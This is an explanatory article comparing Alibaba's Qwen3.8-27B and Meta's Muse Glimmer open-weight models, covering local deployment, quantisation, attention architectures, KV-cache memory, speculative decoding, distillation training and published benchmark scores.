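# Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Meta's Muse Glimmer: two open-weight AI models for personal computers

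## The two models and the basics of running one at home

Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.8-27B are AI language models that are free to download and small enough to run on a personal computer. Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, released Qwen3.8-27B on the evening of 14 August. Some accounts date the Qwen release to Monday 17 August, when press coverage was spreading, but eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026), published that day, puts the upload on the previous Friday. Both are open-weight models, meaning that the company publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its response to any input.

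Both companies built their models for agents. An agent is a program that gives a language model a task and tools, such as a file search or a browser. It carries out the tool calls that the model writes and returns the results to the model until the task is done. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes pointing a coding agent at the source code of Datasette, his database tool, and asking "how does auth work?" Glimmer, running on his own computer, made a long series of tool calls through the code before answering.

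According to Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, the model card that comes with the download, Glimmer has 29.6 billion parameters (weights), about 1.8 billion of them in the part that processes images. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the other model, says Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion. Both models take text and images and reply in text. Qwen3.8-27B also accepts up to about an hour of video. Meta lists only text and images as inputs for Glimmer, but Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) includes working code for asking it questions about short videos. The software passes the model at most 96 frames per clip.

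The models differ more in their context windows. A context window is the largest amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Glimmer's window is 131,072 tokens, or very roughly 100,000 English words. Qwen3.8-27B's is twice that, at 262,144 tokens, and users can extend it to a million by changing the settings, though this may reduce quality somewhat on shorter texts.

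### Where the models come from

Qwen3.8-27B replaces Qwen3.6-27B, a model of the same size that Alibaba released in April 2026. Alibaba said that Qwen3.6-27B beat the company's previous open flagship on the major coding benchmarks. Qwen3.6-27B is a 55.6 GB download, compared with 807 GB for that flagship (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.6-27B*).

The 3.8 generation began on 3 August, when Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max, its largest model to date (Oman Observer, *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet*, 2026). Max is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 95 billion out of 2.4 trillion. Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer are dense models, which use all of their parameters for each token. Alibaba has also published Max's weights, but they are of little use at home. *Qwen3.8*, a guide from Unsloth, which compresses models for local use, lists them at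 4.9 TB in full and 397 GB in the smallest build. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, in the newsletter The Batch, criticizes the open version of Max for lacking some abilities of the paid one, and calls the 27B on a laptop "a fun consolation prize".

Meta trained Glimmer from a closed model, Muse Spark, which it offers only through its own paid interface for developers. Meta had published its earlier Llama models openly, and Raschka, in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, calls Glimmer the company's first open-weight language model since the Llama days. He takes the name for a play on "Spark". Meta made Glimmer by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. In the first phase, Meta trained Glimmer on Muse Spark's logits, the scores that the larger model assigns to every possible next token, according to IT-Online, a South African news site that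 reprinted most of Meta's launch text. These scores hold more information than the one token that the larger model ends up producing. At the launch Meta also promised an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*.

On 4 December 2026, Alibaba released the weights of a newer model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as a model for local deployment and coding. The "A3B" in the name stands for three billion active parameters, so it is a mixture-of-experts model and not a direct replacement for the dense Qwen3.8-27B.

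### What happens when a user sends a prompt

Suppose a user wants a summary of a long contract and would rather not upload it to anyone's server. The user has a PC whose graphics card has 24 GB of memory. One command is enough to start, and Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF*, the download page for the compressed model, supplies it:

```
llama serve -hf unsloth/Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF:UD-Q4_K_M
```

This starts llama.cpp, a free inference engine. An inference engine is the software that loads a trained model and does its arithmetic. Two others, vLLM and SGLang, are more common on servers. llama.cpp downloads the weights from Hugging Face, the main public site for open models, and sets up a chat page that the user opens in a browser. After that, the machine needs no internet connection.

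The letters at the end of the command select a compressed build. In the original release, each weight is a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so 27 billion weights take 54 GB. The real figure is slightly higher because "27B" rounds the count down. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, takes 55.6 GB, which corresponds to 27.8 billion weights. Meta gives a similar figure for Glimmer, over 55 GB, and notes that no consumer graphics card has that much memory. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which loses some accuracy.

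At exactly four bits per weight the model would shrink to 13.5 GB. The usual 4-bit build is about 17 GB, because the format adds a scaling factor for every small block of weights and keeps some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision. The 4-bit build of Qwen3.6-27B that Willison tried in April, at 16.8 GB, works out at about 4.8 bits per weight. The same gap between the simple sum and the real requirement appears at every level of compression:

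| Bits per weight | 27 billion weights, by arithmetic | Total memory needed, according to Unsloth |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 56 GB |
| 8 | 27 GB | 31 GB |
| 6 | 20 GB | 23–26 GB |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 16–19 GB |
| 3 | 10 GB | 12–14 GB |
| 2 | 7 GB | 9–11 GB |

The weights have to be in memory that the chip running the model can read quickly. On a PC with a graphics card, that means VRAM, the card's own memory. If the model is too big for VRAM, llama.cpp can keep part of it in the computer's ordinary memory, but replies are then much slower. Apple's computers have unified memory, which the processor and graphics unit share. Unsloth considers a Mac with 24 GB sufficient for the 4-bit build, though the operating system and open programs use the same memory. Willison likes models of this size on machines with 32 GB or more, which leaves plenty of room for other applications.

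Extras also take up space. Meta's smaller build of Glimmer is 16.8 GB and handles only text. With the image encoder it needs about 19 GB, and about 20 GB with an optional helper model that speeds up writing. That still fits on the 24 GB card.

The user now pastes in the contract and asks for a summary. The engine puts the text into the template the model was trained on and splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 248,000 for Qwen3.8-27B and 202,000 for Glimmer. The reply then has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the engine runs the whole prompt through the model, many tokens at a time. The model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, compute data called keys and values. The engine keeps these in a working memory called the KV cache because the layers will need them again. The cache grows with the context, so a long contract needs memory beyond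 what the weights use.

The second phase is decode. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the engine picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. For a dense model, each step means reading nearly all the weights from memory, which here is 17 GB. Decode speed therefore depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes per second that a chip can read from its memory, and less on how fast the chip calculates. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens from each reading of the weights, because a fast helper guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass. Meta supplies the helper for Glimmer as a separate file. Qwen3.8-27B has one built in, an approach called multi-token prediction (MTP), and Unsloth advises leaving another 1–2 GB free for it.

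The summary may take a while to appear, because both models write out their reasoning first by default, and a token of reasoning takes as long to produce as a token of the answer. A setting for reasoning effort controls how much reasoning they write. Qwen3.8-27B has three levels, starts at the highest, and lets the user turn reasoning off. Glimmer has four levels, starts at the second highest, and doesn't let the user turn reasoning off.

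The inference engine can also spoil a result without the user noticing. One of the commands in Meta's model card reserves 131,072 tokens of context but divides them among four simultaneous requests, which leaves 32,768 for each. If the reasoning fills that space, the request ends with no answer and no error message, and Meta warns that anyone running a benchmark this way will count the missing answer as wrong. Engines also have to support each new design explicitly, so copies of llama.cpp from before Glimmer's launch cannot load it.

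### Why people run models locally

Privacy is the reason people give most often for running a model at home. Meta argues in its launch text that this matters particularly for agents, because a program that manages someone's schedule, drafts messages and organises files needs deep access to personal information, which can stay on the machine if the model is local. This holds only as far as the agent's tools are local too, since an agent that searches the web still sends its queries out.

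Running a model at home can also save money, because a downloaded model has no subscription or charge per token. Constellation Research connects Meta's return to open models with a surge in what companies pay to run AI. The user still has to pay for a suitable machine and its electricity, so the saving depends on how heavily they use the model. A downloaded model can also be used offline, which Meta advertises. It gives the user more control too, because a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time but can't alter a file on the user's own disk. Open weights give some of that control even to people who never run a model themselves. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out that any hosting company can offer the model, so customers can choose a host that keeps no data.

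Qwen's model card refers users who don't want to maintain their own server to Qwen Cloud, the official hosted service. It also announces that a version of the 27B with a million-token context by default will be available there later.

### The laptop label and the challenge to Meta

The first Chinese reports described running Qwen3.8-27B on graphics cards rather than laptops. On 14 August, Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen3.8, Qwen Large Language Model Surpasses 3 Billion Global Downloads* (2026) reported that the model runs smoothly on consumer cards after quantisation. 凤凰网 also mentioned home graphics cards in the headline of *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026), published the same night. Two days later, Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, called 27 billion parameters an excellent size for "a reasonably specced laptop".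 Laptops had reached the headlines by 18 August, when the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS published *阿里巴巴推筆電可運行AI模型 Qwen挑戰Meta開放權重布局*, whose title announces an Alibaba model for laptops and a Qwen challenge to Meta's open-weight plans. The story drew on a report published the day before by the American business channel CNBC.

The articles claim less than their headlines. TVBS says the model runs on some high-end laptops. The Next Web's *Alibaba’s new small model runs on a laptop* narrows its title to "a high-end gaming desktop or a well-equipped laptop", and Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba’s AI strategy bears fruit with 3 billion downloads* also says "some laptops". All three base this on the 17 GB figure, which shows whether the model fits in a laptop's memory. That is a much easier test to pass than running at a useful speed.

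TVBS also reports the view that the release was a response to Meta. It is hard to believe that Alibaba built the model for that reason, since the two launches were four days apart and Alibaba had already released a 27B model in April. But the two companies were certainly watching each other. Meta compared Glimmer with Qwen3.6-27B, and Qwen's results table for the new model includes Glimmer.

Meta also looked far behind Alibaba in August. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported for Bloomberg that people had downloaded Alibaba's open models more than 3 billion times in six months. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba AI Models Hit 3 Billion Downloads, Passing Meta, Google*, a printing of the same story, adds that Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. The size of Alibaba's lead is uncertain, since Asia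 Tech Review gives the 3 billion as a total to date. Counts of derivatives, the modified versions that other developers publish, also vary. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, while Hugging Face data cited by TVBS show 151,448, still 2.6 times the number for Meta's models.

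## How the models are built, and the memory and speed that follow

Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer represent each token as a list of numbers, 5,120 in Qwen3.8-27B and 6,656 in Glimmer. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. One part of each layer fetches information from earlier tokens. The other part, a feed-forward network, processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. Glimmer's feed-forward networks hold 20.7 billion of the 25.2 billion weights in its layers, calculated from the dimensions in Meta's technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026).

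The two models differ mainly in attention, the part that draws on earlier text. It adds fairly little to the download size, but it determines how much extra memory a long document takes, and therefore how much of the advertised context window a home computer can use.

The standard way for a layer to use information from earlier tokens is full attention. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, turns the results into percentages, and mixes the values in those proportions. If the user asks about the notice period in a contract, the query can match the key for "ninety days" however many pages back it appears. The drawback is a KV cache that grows with every token.

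A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Both models save memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. In Qwen3.8-27B, 24 query heads share four sets. Glimmer has more heads per set, with 32 query heads sharing two sets.

### Qwen3.8-27B: a running summary with regular full attention

Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers in 16 groups of four. In each group, three layers use a method called Gated DeltaNet and the fourth uses full attention, according to Qwen's model card. A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a fixed-size summary that it revises as each token arrives, rather than a record of every token.

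Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced the method. The summary is a grid of numbers, S, which works as a lookup table: multiplying S by a key gives back the value stored under that key. When a new token arrives with key k and value v, the layer updates the grid as follows:

```
S_new = α · S_old · (I − β·k·kᵀ) + β·v·kᵀ
```

The expression in brackets erases part of what S held under the key k, and the last term writes the new value in its place. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how complete the replacement is. If β is 1, the new value replaces the old one entirely, and if it is 0.5, the table ends up with the average of the two (when α is 1 and the key has length 1). The gate α, also between 0 and 1, shrinks everything in the table at once, so the layer can clear its memory when the text moves to a new subject. The model recomputes both numbers for each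 token.

Each mechanism comes from an earlier design that lacked the other. Mamba2 had the gate but no targeted erasing, so it could remove one entry only by fading all of them. DeltaNet could replace single entries but could not quickly clear out old material.

The summary is small, and it is the same size after ten tokens as after 200,000. In Qwen3.8-27B, each of the 48 Gated DeltaNet layers has 48 grids of 128 by 128 numbers. That makes 37.7 million numbers in total, which take up 72 MiB at two bytes each or 144 MiB at four. (A MiB is 1,048,576 bytes, slightly more than a megabyte; a GiB is about 1.07 GB.)

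A table of fixed size can hold only so many facts, and its entries start to interfere with each other as it fills. Yang and colleagues measured this by hiding a number in a long text and asking models to retrieve it. A 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model found it every time in texts of about 1,000 tokens, 92% of the time at 4,000 and only 30% of the time at 8,000. Mamba2 found it 17% of the time at 8,000. These were small models with no full attention, so the figures don't carry over to Qwen3.8-27B, but the same limitation explains why Alibaba kept full attention in every fourth layer. Those 16 layers can still look up an exact word, while the others use summaries to process the text with less computation.

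Images and video go through a vision encoder, a separate network that converts them into tokens, which the language model processes along with the text. For the best results on videos of around an hour, Qwen recommends a setting that allows 224,000 video tokens, which takes up most of the 262,144-token window.

A technique called YaRN stretches the window to a million tokens. The full attention layers record word order by rotating parts of each query and key through an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between two tokens reflects the distance between them. Far beyond the trained length, the rotations reach angles that did not occur in training. YaRN rescales them so that longer distances fall within the trained range. The engines that support YaRN apply the same scaling to texts of every length, which is why it can hurt accuracy on short inputs. Qwen advises turning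 it on only when needed and using the smallest sufficient scaling factor, such as 2 for texts of around 524,000 tokens and 4 for a million.

Qwen's model card gives much less detail about training than about the model's layout. It lists a pre-training and a post-training stage and says that the 3.8 generation builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5.

### Muse Glimmer: short-range attention with regular full attention

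Meta solved the same problem with more conventional parts. Glimmer's decoder, the part that reads and writes text, has about 28 billion parameters: 25.2 billion in its 52 layers and 1.3 billion each in the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. Three layers out of every four use sliding-window attention, which is ordinary attention restricted to the most recent 2,048 tokens. The fourth looks at the whole context. (One table in Meta's technical report shows two local layers per group, but the report's text and the model card both give three, and 52 layers don't divide evenly into groups of three.)

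A sliding-window layer stores only recent text, but stores it exactly, while a Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a lossy summary of all the text so far. In Glimmer, only the 13 full attention layers can directly access text more than 2,048 tokens back, though the layers above them can use the information they retrieve.

Glimmer also treats word order differently. Only its sliding-window layers encode position, by rotating their queries and keys. The full attention layers rely on the position information that the sliding-window layers have already added to each token. LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang engine, says in *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) that this design lets the context go beyond the length used in training, and Meta accordingly lists the window as "131,072+". This doesn't show how accurate the model remains at those longer lengths.

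Meta tried to shrink the cache further with a simplified form of multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed list instead of separate keys and values. One version halved the cache, and another kept its size but doubled the number of heads. Both did worse than the existing design on long-context recall tests, so Meta dropped the method.

Meta also chose a dense model on the basis of experiments. It trained three series of progressively larger models, one dense and two mixture-of-experts, and extrapolated each to a full-size model that would fit in 32 GB of VRAM. For each token, the mixture-of-experts designs used one in eight or one in sixteen of their experts, the blocks of weights that such a model switches between. Because they needed less computation per token, they could train on far more text within the same training budget, with 2,800 or 6,000 tokens per parameter compared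 with 550 for the dense design. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports that the dense design still used training compute 2 to 2.5 times more efficiently. Mixture-of-experts models reply much faster on a home computer because they read fewer weights per token, but this comparison covers only quality for a given training budget and memory size.

Glimmer's image encoder has 50 layers of its own. It cuts an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, processes them, and merges each block of four into one token, so a token covers 28 by 28 pixels. A 448 by 448 image becomes 256 tokens. A full HD screenshot becomes about 2,600 tokens, below the limit of 4,096 per image. Meta kept the encoder unchanged throughout training, while the language model learned to interpret its output. Meta says it didn't optimise Glimmer for video.

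### How Meta trained Glimmer

Training had three phases. In pre-training, Glimmer learned from Muse Spark's logits. Meta saved these while Spark was itself in pre-training, keeping only the 256 highest scores at each position out of a vocabulary of 202,048. Suppose the text reads "The lease ends in" and Spark gives "March" 60%, "April" 25% and smaller shares to other words. Ordinary training would tell Glimmer only which word came next in the document. Distillation asks it to match all of the percentages, by minimising a quantity called the KL divergence:

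```
sum over tokens of  p · log(p / q)
```

Here p is Spark's probability for a token and q is Glimmer's. The sum is zero when the two probabilities are identical for every token. Keeping only 256 scores introduces a bias, because Glimmer isn't trained on Spark's scores for the remaining tokens. Meta therefore switched to the ordinary method for the last 5% of pre-training and trained Glimmer on the tokens that actually came next. It then averaged the weights of four copies of the model saved 600 training steps apart, and this average predicted text better than the final copy.

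Mid-training added new abilities in two steps. The first added synthetic data such as worked solutions and written-out reasoning. The second extended the context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and added records of agents using tools. Here Meta stopped using Spark's logits because it considered them less reliable on this kind of data.

Much of Glimmer's agent training data is simulated. Meta's software created fictional people, each with 10 to 14 contacts, and filled their email accounts, calendars and message histories with weeks of material. It then set tasks, which an AI agent carried out using tools that imitated real applications. Meta threw out runs in which the agent failed or made things up. Even in successful runs, it excluded bad tool calls from training so that Glimmer wouldn't learn the mistakes.

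Post-training, the last phase, began with examples of good answers, many of them from Spark. Training a smaller model only on a larger one's answers has the known weakness that it doesn't cover the situations the smaller model reaches after making its own errors. To address this, Meta used on-policy distillation, in which Glimmer writes an answer and Spark supplies its own probabilities for each next token, including after Glimmer has made an error. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports that adding this step consistently improved the results of the reinforcement learning that followed, in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. During reinforcement learning, Meta also created the four levels of reasoning effort by penalising long reasoning more or less heavily depending on the level in the prompt.

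### How much memory a long context takes

The KV cache of Qwen3.8-27B follows directly from the published layout. Only the 16 full attention layers add to it with each token. Each of them stores a key and a value (hence the 2 below) for four heads, with 256 numbers per head and two bytes per number:

```
16 layers × 2 × 4 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes = 64 KiB per token
```

If all 64 layers used full attention with the same heads, the figure would be 256 KiB. Storing the cache in 8-bit numbers halves its size but may reduce accuracy.

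Each layer of Glimmer stores 2 × 2 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes, or 1 KiB, per token in the cache. PyTorch's *Fast, On Device Agentic AI with Muse Glimmer on ExecuTorch* (2026) confirms that 13 of the 52 layers attend to the whole context, so the cache grows by 13 KiB per token. The other 39 layers need to store at most 2,048 tokens each, which adds a fixed 78 MiB.

| Tokens in the context | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B with an 8-bit cache | Qwen3.8-27B if all 64 layers used full attention | Muse Glimmer |
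|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.5 GiB | 0.25 GiB | 2 GiB | 0.2 GiB |
| 32,768 | 2 GiB | 1 GiB | 8 GiB | 0.5 GiB |
| 131,072 | 8 GiB | 4 GiB | 32 GiB | 1.7 GiB |
| 262,144 | 16 GiB | 8 GiB | 64 GiB | beyond the standard window |

Filling Qwen3.8-27B's window therefore takes about as much memory as the 4-bit weights themselves. On a 24 GB card, 17 GB of weights and the 1–2 GB that Unsloth advises for MTP leave 5 or 6 GB for the cache. That holds roughly 76,000 to 92,000 tokens, about a third of the window, and somewhat fewer once the engine takes its working memory. An 8-bit cache would hold twice as many. An hour of video at Qwen's recommended setting needs about 14 GiB of cache. A million tokens with YaRN would need 61 GiB, which is more than nearly all home machines can provide.

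Glimmer's full window fits on the same 24 GB card. Meta's files take up 19.8 GB, including the image encoder (1.4 GB) and the drafter (1.6 GB), and the cache for 131,072 tokens adds 1.8 GB. Qwen3.8-27B has a longer maximum window, but with a 16-bit cache on this card, Glimmer can hold a longer document.

Raschka gives a much smaller gap, with 52 KiB per token for Glimmer and 64 KiB for Qwen3.6-27B, whose cache is the same size as Qwen3.8-27B's. His figure for Glimmer matches a count of all 52 layers, which is right for the first 2,048 tokens. After that, the sliding-window layers can discard an old token for each new one. If the engine does discard them, Glimmer's cache at 131,072 tokens is less than a quarter the size of Qwen's. If it keeps them all, Glimmer needs 6.5 GiB at that length. Meta says that four simultaneous requests with full windows need "a few GB, not tens", which fits the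 smaller cache, calculated above as 6.8 GiB for all four.

Reasoning also takes up cache space. By default, Qwen3.8-27B keeps its reasoning from earlier turns in the context. This lets the engine reuse the existing cache instead of recomputing it, but the context window fills faster over a long agent session.

Running several requests at once takes more memory than these sums suggest. Each request needs its own set of Gated DeltaNet summaries. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B AWQ*, which covers a compressed version of the model on two 24 GB cards, reports room for 697,368 tokens of cache when the engine allows one request at a time and only 32,516 when it allows eight. Seven extra sets of summaries would take about 1 GiB at most, a small fraction of the memory lost, so most of the loss must come from other memory that the engine sets aside for each request. Someone whose agent starts several helpers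 in parallel could have much less room for cache, even with the same model and hardware.

### The speed limit set by memory bandwidth

Because a dense model reads its weights once for every token it writes, memory bandwidth sets an upper limit on decode speed:

```
tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token
```

Nvidia specifies a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s for the RTX 5090, its top consumer card. At that bandwidth, the 17 GB build of Qwen3.8-27B can generate at most 1,792 ÷ 17, or about 105, tokens per second. The limit for Glimmer's 16.8 GB build is practically the same, at about 107. A faster processor with the same memory wouldn't raise either limit.

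Laptop chips have much lower bandwidth. The limit for a 17 GB model is 24 tokens per second at 400 GB/s, 12 at 200 GB/s, and 6 at 100 GB/s. Meta measured 23.7 tokens per second for Glimmer on a MacBook with Apple's M4 Max chip and no speculative decoding, so that chip must have been reading close to 400 GB every second.

A long context lowers the speed limit because the full attention layers read their whole cache for every new token. At 131,072 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B reads another 8.6 GB per token, which lowers the RTX 5090's limit from 105 to 70 tokens per second. Glimmer reads only another 1.8 GB, and its limit is still 96. Glimmer's smaller cache therefore helps with both memory and speed, but only with long inputs. At 8,192 tokens, the limits are 102 for Qwen3.8-27B and 105 for Glimmer.

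Real speeds are lower. On the RTX 5090, Meta measured 74.9 tokens per second for Glimmer without speculative decoding, 70% of the calculated limit. The gap comes from things the formula ignores, such as the time needed to start each of the many small calculations in a layer and bandwidth that goes unused. The formula also slightly underestimates the limit, because it counts the whole file as read for each token, although the model looks up only one row of its input table.

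The formula doesn't cover prefill. During prefill, the engine processes many tokens each time it reads the weights, so computing power is the bottleneck, as *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) notes. As a rule of thumb, a dense model needs two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For Qwen3.8-27B and a 100,000-token contract, that is about 5.4 quadrillion operations before the first word of the answer, not counting attention. A laptop with enough bandwidth to write at a comfortable pace can still take minutes to read a prompt that long.

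### How speculative decoding gets around the limit

During decode, the chip spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Speculative decoding uses the idle computing power to check several tokens proposed by a helper each time the chip reads the weights.

vLLM (2026), in a blog post on the method, gives a simple example. The text so far is "The weather today is". The helper, called the drafter, guesses the next four words: "sunny and warm outside". The main model processes all four in one pass and finds out what it would have written at each position. It agrees with "sunny" and with "and", but in third place it prefers "clear". The engine keeps the first two words, replaces "warm" with "clear", and throws away "outside", because that guess depended on the word before it. One pass of the main model has produced three words. Drafting then starts again from "The weather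 today is sunny and clear".

Using a drafter doesn't make the answers worse, though a bad one can waste time. If the main model always picks its most likely token, the engine accepts only guesses that match it. Both companies recommend random sampling instead. In that case, the engine always accepts a guess if the main model gives it at least as high a probability as the drafter did. Otherwise, it accepts the guess with a probability equal to the main model's probability divided by the drafter's. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution, so the output has exactly the same statistics as the main model's own.

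How much this gains depends on how often the guesses are right. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) assumes that the main model accepts each guess with the same probability a, independently of the others. The first guess then survives with probability a, the second with a², because the first has to survive as well, and so on up to the last of k guesses. The main model always adds one token of its own. The average number of tokens per check is

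```
1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)
```

With a = 0.8 and three guesses, this gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 2.95 tokens.

An acceptance rate of 0.8 is somewhat optimistic for a general-purpose drafter. The original experiments found rates between 0.53 and 0.82, according to *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding*. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) paired a one-billion-parameter drafter with a seven-billion-parameter model. The acceptance rate averaged 0.54 over almost 100,000 guesses, ranging from 0.52 for mathematics to 0.57 for chat. At 0.54, three guesses yield only about two tokens per check, and unlimited guesses would yield fewer than 2.2.

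The same measurements show that the independence assumption is crude. Most guesses were either nearly certain to pass or nearly certain to fail. When easy tokens come in runs, as in the repetitive parts of computer code, a check yields more tokens than the formula predicts from the average acceptance rate.

Drafting also takes time. *Sequoia* (2024) accounts for this by dividing the number of tokens by 1 + k·c, where c is the time for one guess divided by the time for one pass of the main model. If a guess takes a tenth as long as a pass, the 2.95 tokens in the example give a speed-up of 2.27 times.

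#### Qwen's built-in drafter

In Qwen3.8-27B, the drafter is the MTP head, a small extra network that Alibaba trained together with the model. It combines the main model's internal representation of the text with the latest token to predict the next one. To predict further ahead, it feeds its own output back in, one token at a time. vLLM describes this as the general pattern for built-in MTP. According to Qwen's card, the head was "trained with multiple steps", which should improve its later predictions.

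The head takes up 0.85 GB at 16 bits, according to a page for a compressed version of the model at FriendliAI, a hosting company. It must use the main model's table for turning its results into words, since a table for 248,320 tokens would need 2.5 GB by itself. Each guess therefore means reading both the head and the table, which comes to between a tenth and a fifth of the 17 GB for a full pass, depending on how far the build compresses them. With three guesses and an assumed acceptance rate of 0.8, the speed-up would be between 1.8 and 2.3, raising the RTX 5090's limit from 105 tokens per second to somewhere between 190 and 240. A lower acceptance rate would quickly reduce the speed-up.

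#### Glimmer's DFlash drafter

A drafter that works one token at a time has to stay small and can't guess very far ahead, because each further guess takes more time. *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) avoids this with a drafter that receives a block of one known token followed by blanks and predicts all the blanks in a single pass. Glimmer's block has 16 positions, one for the known token and 15 for guesses.

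Guessing 15 tokens in parallel would normally give poor results, because the drafter's later guesses can't depend on its earlier ones. DFlash compensates by copying the main model's internal state at several layers (1, 13, 25, 37 and 49 in Glimmer) as it processes the text, and passing a condensed version to every layer of the drafter. These states already contain hints about what the main model will write several tokens ahead. Without them, Chen and colleagues got speed-ups of only two to three times.

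With them, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model working on problems from the AIME mathematics competition produced an average of 7.1 tokens per check and ran 5.6 times as fast. The speed-up was less than 7.1 because drafting and checking made each cycle about a quarter longer than an ordinary step. In this test, the model always chose its most likely token. With random sampling at temperature 1, the setting Meta recommends for Glimmer, it averaged 4.7 tokens per check and ran 3.6 times as fast. Meta's own speed tests of Glimmer with DFlash also used the most likely token every time, so users who follow its recommended settings will probably see a smaller gain than Meta measured.

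Checking takes up most of the time in a DFlash cycle. *DScale* (2026) profiled DFlash on a server card handling 16 requests at once and found that checking took 83% of the computing time and drafting 11%. A home user's single request is a lighter load, but checking 16 positions still takes more arithmetic than writing one token. A laptop chip has less spare capacity for that arithmetic than a large graphics card, which probably explains much of the difference in Meta's results, where DFlash made Glimmer 3.1 times as fast on the RTX 5090 but only 1.5 times as fast on the M4 Max. One way to adapt is to use shorter blocks. PyTorch's sample command for running Glimmer has the drafter guess three tokens at a time instead of 15.

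## Benchmark scores published by Alibaba and Meta

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. In Alibaba's results, Qwen3.8-27B beats Muse Glimmer on all eight benchmarks with scores for both models. It is probably the better model for coding and for operating a computer. The margins are unreliable, though, because Alibaba appears to have copied Glimmer's scores from Meta, which tested under different conditions. Alibaba also gives no result for MCP Atlas, the tool-use benchmark on which Glimmer had its biggest lead over the previous Qwen model.

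### What the benchmarks test

Anyone testing a model as an agent has to choose a harness, the agent program that runs the model. Testers who use different harnesses can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

SWE-bench Pro tests how well an AI agent can work on existing software. In a hypothetical task, a photo app loses its captions whenever a user exports an album. The agent gets the app's source code and a description of the fault, and has to find and change the code responsible. Tests that the agent hasn't seen then check that the captions survive and that the rest of the app still works. The benchmark has 731 tasks, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, which also describes the other benchmarks.

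Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks in areas such as system administration, data processing and security, which an agent carries out by typing commands. In OSWorld-Verified, the agent operates a complete Ubuntu desktop. It sees only screenshots and can only click, scroll and type. A program then inspects the machine to check whether the agent completed the task.

MCP Atlas gives the model more than 20 tool servers, including Notion, a note-taking service, and Twelve Data, which supplies market prices. For example, the model might have to find which company on a Notion list had the share price that rose most last month, by reading the list, requesting the prices and comparing them. A second AI model grades the answer against the facts it should contain.

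The other main benchmarks don't require tools. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. IFBench has 294 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as how many times a word must appear. Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions in dozens of subjects, and even experts find them difficult.

### Alibaba's results

Qwen's model card compares Qwen3.8-27B with its predecessor, Muse Glimmer and Claude Opus 4.6 at its "Max" setting. Claude Opus 4.6 is a closed model from the American company Anthropic. The main scores are below, with a dash where Alibaba gives none.

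| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B | Muse Glimmer | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.7 | 51.2 | 53.5 | 53.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0 | 51.7 | 63.4 | 78.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing a whole code library) | 42.3 | – | 36.2 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 90.3 | – | 83.9 | 88.8 |
| QwenSWEBench (in-house, coding) | 79.0 | – | 49.3 | 63.8 |
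| CoWorkBench (in-house, office work) | 70.7 | – | 61.0 | 68.2 |
| IFBench | 79.5 | 77.0 | 69.1 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.2 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.8 | 22.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 84.3 | 65.9 | 63.9 | 72.7 |
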